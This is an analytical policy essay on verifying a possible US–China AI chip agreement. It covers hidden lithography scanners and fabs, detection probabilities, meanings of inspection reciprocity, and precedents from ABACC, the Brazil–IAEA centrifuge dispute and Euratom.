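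*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. The conflict with the dates from Shenzhen is smaller than it seems, because a prototype that prints a few working chips in 2030 could still be years away from running reliably in a fab. ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers only began selling chips made with the technology in 2019. The experts also suspect that some Chinese announcements are meant to attract funding or to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. China may therefore have reasons to exaggerate some projects while hiding others.

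To keep the Shenzhen project secret, its managers had recruits work under false names, and Huawei isolated its semiconductor teams from one another. Reuters still learned of the prototype within a year of its completion. The wider effort had also left public traces, including patents on EUV light sources and recruitment notices offering researchers "uncapped" salaries. This suggests that a large programme is hard to keep secret for many years, but the evidence is weak because nobody can count the projects that have not leaked.

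Since the prototype makes no chips, leaving it out of a declaration would not change an estimate of China's current production. The omission might be allowed if the agreement covered only machines in production fabs. But if the design worked, China could begin building EUV machines that no foreign supplier had recorded, and inspectors would want to know about those machines before the first one reached a fab.

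### What the United States could keep from inspectors

The United States could hardly hide a scanner from someone with the makers' records, but it has reason to hide what some of its scanners print. In 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $3 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme meant to produce advanced chips for the military. Sandia National Laboratories makes chips for nuclear weapons in its own fab, though their features are much coarser than an AI processor needs.

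ASML would know about Intel's scanners, but Washington would probably refuse to let Chinese inspectors onto a production line making military chips. China would then be unable to tell whether the closed area contained weapons chips or undeclared AI processors. The same problem would arise in China, where the state treats the Shenzhen laboratory as a matter of national security.

Two American start-ups could also create gaps. Substrate plans to use its X-ray machines in its own fabs instead of selling them. If it succeeds, the machines would have no sales records, much like Chinese machines built and used within one group of companies. An inspector might find xLight's light source installed as an upgrade to an ASML machine already on the list.

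In December 2025, the US Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to invest $150 million in xLight in return for equity. Silicon Canals notes that this gives the department that accused ASML a stake in technology that could weaken ASML's monopoly, although no public evidence connects the stake to the accusation.

The United States could also comply at home while production grew elsewhere. If an agreement limited chipmaking in the United States, Nvidia could order more processors from TSMC in Taiwan without anyone moving or hiding a scanner. ASML's list of EUV machines would at least help China estimate how much capacity Taiwan had.

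No public report describes a secret American scanner programme on the scale of the one in Shenzhen. The United States has less need for one, since its fabs can buy ASML's best machines. But Western journalists and analysts have looked much harder for hidden capacity in China than in the United States, so the lack of reports should not reassure Chinese negotiators very much.

### What 20 hidden machines could produce

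Suppose that China left 20 imported immersion machines out of its declaration, or about 6 percent of those delivered since 2012. With the same generous assumptions as before, the wafer-output formula gives:

20 × 275 × 8,760 × 0.70 ÷ 60 ≈ 560,000 wafers a year

The table below shows how this illustrative figure changes with other assumptions. It still assumes, as in the earlier calculations, that each wafer holds 60 processors, one in five of them works, and each accelerator uses two.

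| 20 hidden machines | Wafers a year | Accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| Imported, 70% utilisation, 60 exposures per wafer | 560,000 | 3.4 million |
| Imported, 70% utilisation, 100 exposures | 340,000 | 2.0 million |
| Imported, 50% utilisation, 100 exposures | 240,000 | 1.4 million |
| Home-built, 100 wafers an hour, 40% utilisation, 100 exposures | 70,000 | 420,000 |

Meeting Huawei's 2026 target would take about 133,000 wafers at the same yield. Between 5 and 11 imported machines could print that many, depending on whether they performed as in the first or third row of the table. A declaration could therefore be 97 percent complete and still omit enough scanners to supply China's largest AI chip designer. The speed of the home-built machines is a guess, but hiding 20 of them would do much less damage to an agreement.

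These figures cover only lithography, and a secret fab would need much more. Matching the first row's output would take about 13 dry machines for the coarser layers, if they ran at the same speed and each wafer needed around 40 further exposures.

A hidden fab would also need machines to etch the wafers, deposit new material and measure the results. Chinese companies supplied more than 40 percent of the etching and deposition equipment that the country's fabs bought in 2025, but only 25 percent of the measuring equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. Records from the American and Japanese makers of such tools could therefore expose a hidden fab even if its scanners went undetected. Similarly, an analyst quoted by Hawkins and Leonard says China would probably also need sophisticated equipment from other foreign companies to make advanced chips with the alleged EUV machine.

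The fab would also need a lot of photoresist. At the rate in the first row, the 20 immersion machines would make about 34 million exposures a year, and the fab would have to coat a wafer with photoresist before nearly every one. Much of the best photoresist comes from Japan. Other supplies would include masks, very pure water and gases, and a steady flow of spare parts.

A fab of this size would probably employ well over a thousand people and draw tens of megawatts of electricity around the clock. Its workers might talk, as people in Shenzhen did. The power company could see the demand, but smelters, paper mills and ordinary fabs also run day and night, so it would not prove that the site was making AI chips.

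All this makes it unlikely that either country could build a large new fab without the other noticing. An undeclared production line at a known fab would be harder to find, because the power use, deliveries and staff would have an ordinary explanation. Satellites could not help much there, so inspectors would have to go inside.

### The dispute over detection

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make the most direct published judgement on secret fabs in *How to Catch a GPU*, which considers how to enforce an AI agreement that requires monitoring of all computing power above some threshold. They write that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for the coming years.

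They also expect it to become less true as better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computing power. An agreement would then have to lower its threshold to control ever smaller groups of chips, and a smaller or less advanced fab could make enough to break it.

This might take very little lithography. Suppose, for illustration, a Chinese accelerator does half the work of an Nvidia H100, a common unit for comparing AI chips. A cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would then need 200,000 accelerators, or about 33,000 wafers. At 12,000 wafers per scanner a year (the third row of the table), three scanners could print them in under a year. For a cluster a tenth of that size, one scanner would need about three and a half months. The rest of the fab would be harder to shrink, because even a small production line needs nearly every type of tool.

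Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden data centres would become a problem before hidden fabs do, because at any given threshold the fab would be larger and easier to find than the building that housed its chips. They judge that satellites can reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to conceal them. Below that, a data centre's cooling equipment starts to look like that of a hospital or hotel. They would not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s even now.

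The paper's conclusion about fabs is reasonable but has limits when applied to China. The paper does not calculate how small a covert fab could be. Its case for monitoring production rests on a concentrated industry, in which TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and three companies make the fast memory for AI accelerators. China's AI chips increasingly come from a separate supply chain, with SMIC using immersion machines and other Chinese companies trying to supply the memory. The paper also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other, which is the hard part of a reciprocal agreement. Inspectors would have to find a fab that a government was hiding from its rival and guarding with its own police.

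*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for an AI agreement, is more optimistic and estimates that 98.5 percent of existing chips are traceable. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. Governments with access to company records could presumably trace more chips than outside researchers can, so the two estimates may be compatible.

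Both concern chips, and neither can be applied to scanners. Imported scanners should be easier to trace, but missing one matters much more. If inspectors overlooked 1.5 percent of the world's AI chips, they would miss about 300,000, and that number would not grow by itself. The same share of China's imported immersion machines is five, which on the most generous assumptions in the table could print enough processors for 840,000 accelerators every year.

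## What can reciprocity mean when the fleets are unequal?

Because a few missing scanners could supply a large AI chip programme, each government would care a great deal about how closely it could inspect the other. Reciprocity sounds like a fair way to settle this, but negotiators could mean at least five things by it:

- The same legal rights: each country may inspect the other under identical rules.
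- The same number of inspections: each country receives, say, five visits a year.
- Inspections in proportion to holdings: a country with four times as many sites or machines receives four times as many visits.
- The same confidence: each country has an equal chance of detecting a violation by the other.
- The same burden: inspections cost both countries equally in exposed secrets and lost production time.

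Two countries with identical fleets and similar secrets could satisfy all five kinds of equality at once, but the United States and China would have to decide which kinds mattered most.

### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in International Relations*, distinguished two forms of reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange things of equal value, as when two countries each agree to scrap 100 missiles. In diffuse reciprocity, partners are less strict about equal value, may see each other as members of a group, and rely more on a sense of obligation. Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who contrasted economic exchange, where the parties specify exactly what each will get and need no trust, with social exchange, where people return favours more loosely.

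The United States and China trust each other little, so an inspection agreement would probably have to start from specific reciprocity. That requires them to agree on what to count. A visit to a fab with EUV machines can reveal far more than a visit to a fab making 90 nm chips, so a one-for-one exchange of visits might not be equal.

The timing of visits also matters. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations*, an article on how states trade favours, points out that when two parties take turns, the one that goes first risks being exploited and has to trust the other. If the United States opened a fab in March and China was due to open one in September, the United States would carry that risk for six months. Simultaneous visits would avoid this risk.

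*Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) observes that scholars have mostly recognised two patterns of reciprocity, one in which states insist on both equal value and strict conditions and one in which they are relaxed about both. An inspection agreement could relax the demand for equal value but keep the strict conditions, by allowing more visits to one country than to the other while letting either country suspend its visits as soon as the other did.

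### Ten sites and forty sites

A hypothetical example, not modelled on either country, shows how far the five meanings can diverge. Suppose State A declares 10 sites, State B declares 40, and each has a violation at one of its declared sites. Inspectors pick sites at random, visit no site twice in a year, and always recognise the violation if they reach the right site. With five visits a year, they have a 50 percent chance of finding the violation in A (5 in 10) but only a 12.5 percent chance in B (5 in 40). They would need 20 visits to reach 50 percent in B.

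The general formula for the chance of finding at least one violation is:

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

N is the number of declared sites, k is the number with violations, and n is the number of visits. C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N, and C(N − k, n) is the number of those choices that miss every violation. In State A, there are 252 ways to choose five sites from ten, and 126 of them, or 50 percent, miss the site with the violation. Kim's *A comparison of sample allocation between simply applied standard binomial approximation* uses the same probability distribution to calculate sample sizes for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

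With a single violation, the formula simplifies to n/N, the share of sites that inspectors visit. Equal confidence then requires inspecting the same share of sites in A and B. If the violation continued and inspectors drew a fresh sample every year, they would take an average of two years to find it in A and, with five visits a year, eight years in B. AI chips made in the meantime could already be in use.

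The result changes if B's violations are spread over more sites. Suppose four of B's 40 sites have violations, the same share as one in ten. Five visits have a 43 percent chance of finding at least one of them, and seven are enough to pass 50 percent. So for at least an even chance of detection, B needs seven visits if inspectors are looking for violations at a tenth of its sites, but 20 if they are looking for a single site. The stricter standard makes more sense for AI chips, because a hidden production line is just as useful to a large country as to a small one.

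*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking how countries use their AI chips, reaches a similar result. The number of chips that inspectors must examine grows roughly in proportion to the country's stockpile, and the fraction they must examine falls as the forbidden training run gets larger.

Real inspectors would also miss some violations. If they recognised the violation in only 80 percent of visits to the right site, B would need 25 visits instead of 20. Home-built or modified machines could be harder to assess than machines that still match their maker's records, so two countries with the same number of sites might need different numbers of visits.

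The table compares the meanings of reciprocity using the original example. The last row assumes that a visit to A exposes twice as much sensitive information as a visit to B.

| Meaning | Visits to A | Visits to B | Chance of detection in A | Chance of detection in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same legal rights | Not fixed | Not fixed | Depends on visits | Depends on visits |
| Same number | 5 | 5 | 50% | 12.5% |
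| In proportion to sites | 5 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Same confidence | 5 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Same burden | 5 | 10 | 50% | 25% |

Inspecting in proportion to holdings and inspecting for equal confidence would give different results in practice, though they give the same result in this example. "Holdings" could mean sites, machines or capacity. On the earlier guesses about speed, 25 Chinese-built immersion machines could process only as many wafers as about five of ASML's, so China would receive 25 units of inspection if holdings meant machines and about five if they meant capacity. A proportional rule also rewards a country for leaving sites off its list. If B omitted eight sites, it would receive 16 visits instead of 20, and it would keep inspectors away from those eight sites.

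### How much confidence is enough?

Fifty percent is only an example. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material. It accepts some risk because the returns from further measurements diminish quickly. In the example, a 90 percent chance of detection would take nine visits to A and 36 to B, which is close to inspecting everything.

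No statistical method can determine how much risk a government should accept. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. He describes both numbers as political judgements and warns that opponents of an AI agreement could treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Writing a target percentage into the agreement would give its supporters some defence against this, although opponents could still say the target was too low.

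The selection also has to be random, because if B could choose which sites to show, it would never choose the one with the violation. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) addresses this problem for audits of private data. The data's owner first permanently registers a coded fingerprint of every item on its list. A few seconds later, a network that neither the owner nor the auditors control publishes a random number that determines which items the owner must reveal.

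Governments could use a similar method to draw inspection sites, provided that each could register only one list. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the owner's chance of escaping detection if it secretly registers several lists and keeps the draw most favorable to it. If ten of 1,000 items are bad and inspectors check 100, the owner escapes detection 35 percent of the time with one list and 88 percent of the time with five.

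The method would let a government keep a site's location secret until the draw selected it. That might appeal to both militaries, but it would work poorly for scanners because inspectors need the full list to compare it with the makers' sales records.

A fixed annual quota has another weakness, because the inspected country can count how many visits remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies this situation, in which an inspector must spread a limited number of visits over a longer period. If B had received its fifth and last visit by September, it could safely break the rules until the new year, so inspectors would have to hold some visits back. This is harder with five visits than with 20, so an equal quota would put those inspecting the larger fleet at a further disadvantage.

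### The plant that is not on the list

If B moves its violation to an undeclared forty-first plant, inspectors will have no chance of finding it, even if they visit all 40 declared sites.

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) distinguishes two tasks for arms control inspectors. They must check correctness, meaning that a country uses its declared equipment as it said it would, and completeness, meaning that it has declared all its equipment. Visits to declared sites mainly test correctness. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) had already warned that a violator might tamper with the set of items from which inspectors draw their sample.

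Equal confidence therefore also requires challenge inspections, in which one country demands short-notice access to a place the other has not declared. The number needed depends mostly on intelligence. If each challenge has an independent chance r of exposing the secret plant, the chance that at least one of c challenges succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − r)^c

With good leads and r at 30 percent, two challenges are enough to pass 50 percent. At 10 percent it takes seven, and at 5 percent it takes 14. These values of r are invented, but they show that better information can replace many visits.

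Inspectors would have no hope of finding small sites by searching without leads. Parshall considers groups of as few as 16 AI chips hidden inside larger American businesses. In many of his scenarios, finding them would take about as many inspections as the US workplace safety regulator carries out, roughly 30,000 a year. Most buildings are far too small for a fab, so inspectors looking for one would have far fewer places to consider. They could also tolerate a few days' delay, since nobody can quickly move a row of scanners, whereas a truck could remove the chips.

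*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists challenge inspections as an option for data centres. It separately proposes fab inspections that would use the number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on chip production. An agreement on scanners would need both challenge inspections and machine counts at fabs.

### Why both countries would have to accept challenges

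B needs to be able to challenge A, even though only B has a secret plant in the example. The two governments would not know the facts that the example stipulates, and China cannot simply assume that the United States has no undeclared production.

If only one country had the right to make challenges, the agreement would also imply that the other was suspected of cheating. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to sign an agreement that singled it out in this way. A mutual right avoids this problem, and the two countries don't have to use it equally. Washington might make four challenges in a year when Beijing made none.

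Mutual rights also discourage a country from demanding access it would refuse to give. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that American officials later concluded they could not accept their own proposal because Soviet inspectors might learn too much. The two governments settled on narrower access. If the inspections had applied only to the Soviet Union, Washington would have been under less pressure to reconsider, but Moscow would have had no reason to sign.

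Mutual challenges would still be open to abuse. If American inspectors demanded entry to the Shenzhen laboratory, China could respond by demanding entry to an Intel line making military chips, even if it suspected nothing there. An annual limit on challenges would contain this retaliation, but it would again let a violator count the visits. Requiring evidence for each challenge would help less than it seems, because a government might have to reveal a spy or an intercepted message to provide it.

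### Why the same rules can expose different secrets

Inspections would probably take up little production time. If, as assumed earlier, an immersion machine runs at 275 wafers an hour with 70 percent utilisation, and each wafer needs 100 exposures, stopping the machine for a whole day would reduce its output by about 46 wafers out of roughly 17,000 a year. The loss would be larger if visitors contaminated the clean room or disrupted a delicate process.

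How much delay each site faces depends on how visits are allocated. With five visits to each country, an average site in A would receive inspectors every second year and one in B every eighth year. Proportional visits would give every site the same frequency, but B would have to host four times as many inspections as A.

A more serious problem is that the same inspection rule would expose more manufacturing secrets in the country with the more advanced machines. If both countries let inspectors examine any scanner, its settings and the wafers it is exposing, Chinese inspectors in Arizona could learn how TSMC and Intel run EUV machines that China cannot buy. American inspectors in a Shanghai fab would see ASML immersion machines that their own side understands well.

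China would have different things to lose. Inspectors might discover which foreign parts its home-built scanners still need and who supplies them, and the United States could use that information to tighten export controls. A weaker country may be as anxious to hide its shortages as a stronger one is to hide its best technology. Coe and Vaynman describe how Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars, partly because inspections would have revealed how low its stocks had fallen.

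Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model to explain why this problem prevents so many agreements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would gain more from exploiting what it learned than from keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible if the minimum needed to deter cheating is above the maximum that is safe to reveal. The minimum rises when cheating is quick and valuable, and the maximum falls when a site holds many unrelated secrets or belongs to a more secretive state.

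Applied separately to each country, the model suggests why identical inspections might fail where unequal ones could work. Measure the intensity of monitoring by the chance of detecting a violation, and suppose the limits were as follows:

| Country inspected | Minimum its rival needs | Maximum it can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30% | 60% |
| China | 70% | 80% |

The numbers in the table are invented. Monitoring at 50 percent in the United States and 75 percent in China would satisfy both governments, but no single level applied to both countries would. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, a War on the Rocks article, urge the United States to consider arms agreements with asymmetric terms. The table shows a situation in which only such terms would work.

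Narrower inspections could reduce the problem. For the missile treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. A fab might let inspectors read a scanner's serial number and exposure count while covering its settings and the wafers. Inspectors would then know how much the machine had printed, but they would need another way to tell whether it had printed AI processors.

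### What each government would probably want

Neither government has published a position on scanner inspections, so their preferences can only be inferred. Each would be both inspector and inspected. Harack, Trager and colleagues call these roles the Verifier and the Prover in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Each government would naturally want strict inspections in the other country and light ones at home.

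The United States would have good reason to favour equal confidence over equal numbers of visits. The agreement would exist to detect violations, and equal visits could give China a much better chance of detecting them. American negotiators could add that China already has other ways to learn about American industry. *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War policy paper from the Heritage Foundation, argued that Moscow could check American compliance by following the press, public debate and congressional hearings, while Washington had no such view of the Soviet Union. The United States is similarly more open than China, although the size of its scanner fleet is not public.

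China would have good reason to favour equal numbers of visits and strict limits on what inspectors may see. Equal numbers are easy to check and treat neither country as a suspect. Soviet negotiators took a comparable view during the Cold War, holding that verification should respect sovereign rights and collect only the information needed to check specific obligations, according to *Technology and politics*, a study from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI.

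Beijing could also argue that equal openness would be unsafe for the weaker side. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* notes that the United States then had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about their locations. Washington could have used the photographs to find those forces and plan an attack, as well as to reassure itself that the Soviets were not preparing a surprise attack. American officials could similarly use a list of the foreign parts in China's scanners both to help verify an agreement and to decide which exports to block.

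China could also argue that inspections in the United States cannot provide equal confidence, however many there are, because most American-designed AI processors are made in Taiwan. This is a strong objection to the American position but a weaker argument for equal numbers of visits, since those would not cover Taiwan either.

Both governments might change their minds once inspections became a real possibility. The United States proposed intrusive inspections far more often than the Soviet Union did, but SIPRI doubts that it would always have welcomed them. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, remarked that the aircraft maker Lockheed might not like to see "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works". Intel and TSMC could feel the same about Chinese engineers. China might find equal confidence more attractive if it began to suspect a secret American production line.

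### Can one meaning serve as the rule?

None of the five kinds of reciprocity would work alone. Equal rights do not determine how many visits there should be, and equal numbers of visits can leave one country with a much poorer chance of detection. Proportional visits reward a country for leaving sites off its list. Equal confidence comes closest to the purpose of an inspection agreement, but nobody can calculate it for undeclared plants, because their number is unknown. Nobody can measure burden well enough to balance it either, because each country would have an incentive to exaggerate the value of its secrets.

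Some of the meanings are easier to combine than they first appear. Consider an illustrative agreement with three rules:

1. Each country may inspect half of the other's declared sites every year, chosen at random.
2. Each may also demand four challenge inspections a year.
3. Inspectors may record only agreed information about each machine, and the host may cover everything else.

The rules are worded the same for both countries, so their legal rights are equal. In the example, the first rule produces five visits to A and 20 to B, which gives a 50 percent chance of finding a single violation at a declared site in either country. The second rule gives both countries the same number of inspections for undeclared sites, because nobody knows how many of these sites exist and the number of inspections therefore can't be proportional. The third rule limits the burden on both countries without trying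 to make it equal.

B might still object to hosting four times as many routine visits. A could answer that, under the same rule, it would also host 20 visits if it had 40 sites. That rule is easier to defend than a treaty that simply lists five visits for one country and 20 for the other.

The combination would leave challenge inspections less likely to expose a secret plant in the more secretive country. Suppose each challenge has a 30 percent chance of exposing a plant in the more open country and a 10 percent chance in the more secretive one. The chance that at least one of four challenges succeeds would then be 76 percent in the first country and 34 percent in the second. The more secretive country would have to accept 14 challenges a year to match the 76 percent, while its rival accepted four, and it would almost certainly refuse. Better leads would be easier to negotiate, because raising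 the chance per challenge from 10 to 30 percent would close the gap without adding visits.

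## How did earlier inspection agreements treat unequal parties?

Governments have inspected each other on unequal terms before, and their agreements combined the five meanings of reciprocity in different ways. Argentina and Brazil run a joint inspection agency as equal partners, but its inspectors spend far more time in Brazil. France and Britain opened their civil nuclear plants to European inspectors but kept their weapons programmes closed. Washington and Moscow tried equal quotas for missile sites and proportional quotas for tanks and artillery. They also tried mutual visits to nuclear reactors, although some of the visited reactors in Russia were still running and none of those in the United States were.

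### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil were both developing technology that could have led to a nuclear bomb, and each suspected the other. Both secretly built plants to enrich uranium, a process that can yield reactor fuel or weapons material. Argentina's plant used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers. Brazil's navy used centrifuges, which separate the gas by spinning it. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that Brazil considered its centrifuge design a valuable commercial secret because the design used two magnetic bearings instead of one. Diffusion was an older technology, so Argentina probably had less to lose from an inspection.

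Argentina and Brazil began by letting each other visit their enrichment sites. *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle, 1999) recounts that in December 1986 Argentine officials toured a laboratory where Brazil's navy had secretly worked on enrichment. Brazil's president visited the Argentine diffusion plant seven months later. An Argentine delegation saw the Brazilian centrifuge plant in 1988, according to a chronology by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear security.

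In 1991 Brazil and Argentina put all their nuclear material under one set of rules, including material held by their armed forces. They originally planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. According to the history *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), negotiators then realised that anything odd an inspector found could start a quarrel between the governments. They instead created a joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which a Brazilian naval expert compared to cotton placed between two crystals.

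ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by Argentina and Brazil, treats the two countries equally in almost every way. Its *Annual Report 2024* lists two commissioners and six secretariat members from each country, and the top post alternates between them every year. Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian plants, and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones. The two governments also split the budget equally, according to *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap 2022).

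The amount of inspection is another matter. Marco Marzo, an ABACC official, explained the method in a 1996 talk transcribed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. ABACC decides how often to inspect a plant by looking at the type and quantity of its nuclear material, its strategic importance, its links to other plants and the quality of its operator's measurements. Both countries follow the same criteria, with these results in 2024:

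| | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Of which unannounced | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspections and design visits together | 91 | 82 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |
| Inspector-days per facility | 3.1 | 15.5 |

Argentina received slightly more visits, but Brazil, with half as many facilities, received two and a half times as many inspector-days. Part of the gap arose because Brazil moved used fuel from a power reactor into dry storage between April and September, which required inspectors to be there almost continuously. This unusual job helped raise the total inspection effort from its 2023 level, by nearly 40 percent according to one part of the annual report and by 60 percent according to another. If the whole increase was in Brazil, its total without the extra work would have been about 180 to 230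 inspector-days, still two to three times as many per facility as in Argentina.

Negotiators of a US–China agreement would have to choose just as carefully how to count inspections. If they promised each country 80 or 90 visits, they could call the arrangement equal even if a visit lasted an afternoon in one country's fabs and a week in the other's.

A second agreement, signed in December 1991, brought in the IAEA to check both countries. Its text, the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), uses formulas to cap routine inspections at larger plants. For a plant making ordinary reactor fuel, the yearly cap is:

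one-third of a person-year + 0.4 × E person-days

E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput of nuclear material, whichever is greater, measured in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms (1,000 × 0.04²), while a tonne of weapons uranium enriched to 90 percent counts as 810.

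A scanner agreement could use a similar formula, weighting machines by output and adding inspection days for those that have no foreign maker's records. Weighting by output alone would send few inspectors to China's slower home-built machines, which American officials know least about. The nuclear agreement similarly considers the quality of a country's accounting.

### How Brazil protected its centrifuges

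The IAEA agreement requires inspectors to protect technological secrets. A country can ask them to study sensitive designs on its own premises, so no copy has to leave. These provisions apply to both countries, although Brazil had more use for them.

ABACC began unannounced inspections at Brazil's small centrifuge plant in 1995. The operator could delay the inspectors at the door for up to two hours. ABACC's Argentine planning officer kept the dates secret by arranging each inspection without telling Marzo, the Brazilian counterpart, until it was over. Marzo, Lee Gonzales and colleagues, in *Regional Safeguards Arrangements*, put the yearly effort at this plant at about 30 inspector-days, including three unannounced inspections, compared with 21 inspector-days at an Argentine factory making reactor fuel.

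A larger centrifuge plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, tested the arrangement in 2004. When IAEA inspectors arrived in April, Brazilian officials kept them from seeing many centrifuge components and let them monitor only the area around the plant and the uranium going in and out. Brazil reportedly feared that two hours would not be enough to cover everything sensitive. In October inspectors saw pipes and valves, but panels hid the other components. Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that the IAEA accepted Brazil's proposal in November. Its director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the arrangement would allow credible inspections while protecting commercial secrets.

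According to Squassoni and Fite, the compromise let Brazil hide the bearings in the plant's first section but required it to redesign the casings for later sections. Inspectors would rely on extra surveillance at the points where uranium gas entered and left the machines. Uranium is hard to make disappear, so if inspectors know how much gas went in, how much came out and how enriched it is, they can account for the material without seeing the bearings.

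The exposure count of a covered scanner would give inspectors similar but weaker evidence. A uranium sample shows its enrichment level without revealing the centrifuge's design, but the wafer pattern that would identify an AI processor is itself a trade secret.

Covers can also hide where a machine came from. During the Resende dispute, there were persistent rumours that Brazil was hiding centrifuge technology it had obtained covertly from abroad. China could face the same suspicion if it covered the optics of its home-built scanners, because one of them reportedly contains Zeiss lenses. The IAEA did not have to establish where Brazil's technology came from, because its job was to account for uranium. Inspectors tracing missing ASML machines, however, would want to know who made the covered lenses.

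The Brazilian precedent is less useful for factories that build the machines. In the 1996 talk, Marzo predicted that both countries would refuse an IAEA request to visit a centrifuge factory, because it never handles nuclear material. American inspectors would be strongly interested in the equivalent Chinese sites, the workshops that build scanners. The enrichment plant is more like a fab, where inspections would be easier to negotiate.

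ABACC had an informal way of watching for undeclared work. Marzo argued that Brazil and Argentina had so few nuclear specialists, who met so often, that a secret project would probably come to light. Nearly all of these specialists worked for ABACC as advisers or inspectors. China's scanner effort, by contrast, involves thousands of companies, and its engineers do not serve on joint teams with Americans.

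ABACC has settled disagreements quickly. Marzo described a case in which a plant operator refused to give inspectors information they needed. ABACC alerted its four commissioners, the matter went up to that country's president, and inspectors had the information a week later. Marzo doubted that the IAEA could move so fast, since its governing board might not meet for three months. A US–China commission could copy this route to the presidents, but it would work only if both presidents wanted the inspection to succeed.

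*Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (Marzo, 2025) reports more than 3,500 ABACC inspections, over 350 of them unannounced. In 2024, the agency found no evidence that Brazil or Argentina had broken the agreement. This record of cooperation is impressive but provides little evidence of whether ABACC would catch a determined cheat, because both governments had largely lost interest in the bomb by the time inspections began.

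### Euratom's military exemption

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has inspected nuclear material in Western Europe since the late 1950s. France, one of its six founders, tested a nuclear bomb in 1960. Britain was already a nuclear power when it joined in 1973, and it left in 2020. The other members had no nuclear weapons of their own, so Euratom's inspectors worked in countries with very different rights.

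The founding treaty made this possible by giving inspectors a narrow task. Under Article 77, they check that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its owner has declared, so a member can comply while having a weapons programme. Article 84 exempts material intended for defence while it is being processed for that purpose or after it has moved to a military site. Civil plants in France and Britain still had to keep accounts and admit Euratom inspectors, as plants in West Germany or Italy did.

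The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, but did not require this of the nuclear powers. West Germany and others worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets, while their American and British competitors would face neither problem. In December 1967, while the treaty was still being negotiated, the United States and Britain offered to open their civil plants to the IAEA as well. France later made a narrower offer. The IAEA could choose which of the offered plants to inspect, and usually chose only a few.

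The non-weapon members had reasons to accept these terms. West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. Membership also brought access to American nuclear fuel and technology. Euratom inspected French and German civil plants under the same rules, which addressed much of the commercial complaint but left the military inequality in place.

Britain replaced its Euratom arrangements with a domestic inspectorate and new agreements with the IAEA. The preamble to one of these, a protocol published by the UK government (2018), calls for every precaution to protect "commercial, technological and industrial secrets". The IAEA inspects Britain's civil nuclear industry even though the country has a weapons programme, and according to Marzo, Britain is still among the countries whose safeguards cost the IAEA most.

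A scanner agreement could follow Euratom by inspecting commercial fabs and exempting military ones, which might satisfy Washington's concern about Intel's military production and Beijing's about the Shenzhen laboratory. Euratom's exemption was fairly harmless because its inspectors were not trying to limit French or British weapons. An AI agreement, however, would probably aim to limit total computing power, and an exempt military fab could make AI processors as easily as an inspected one.

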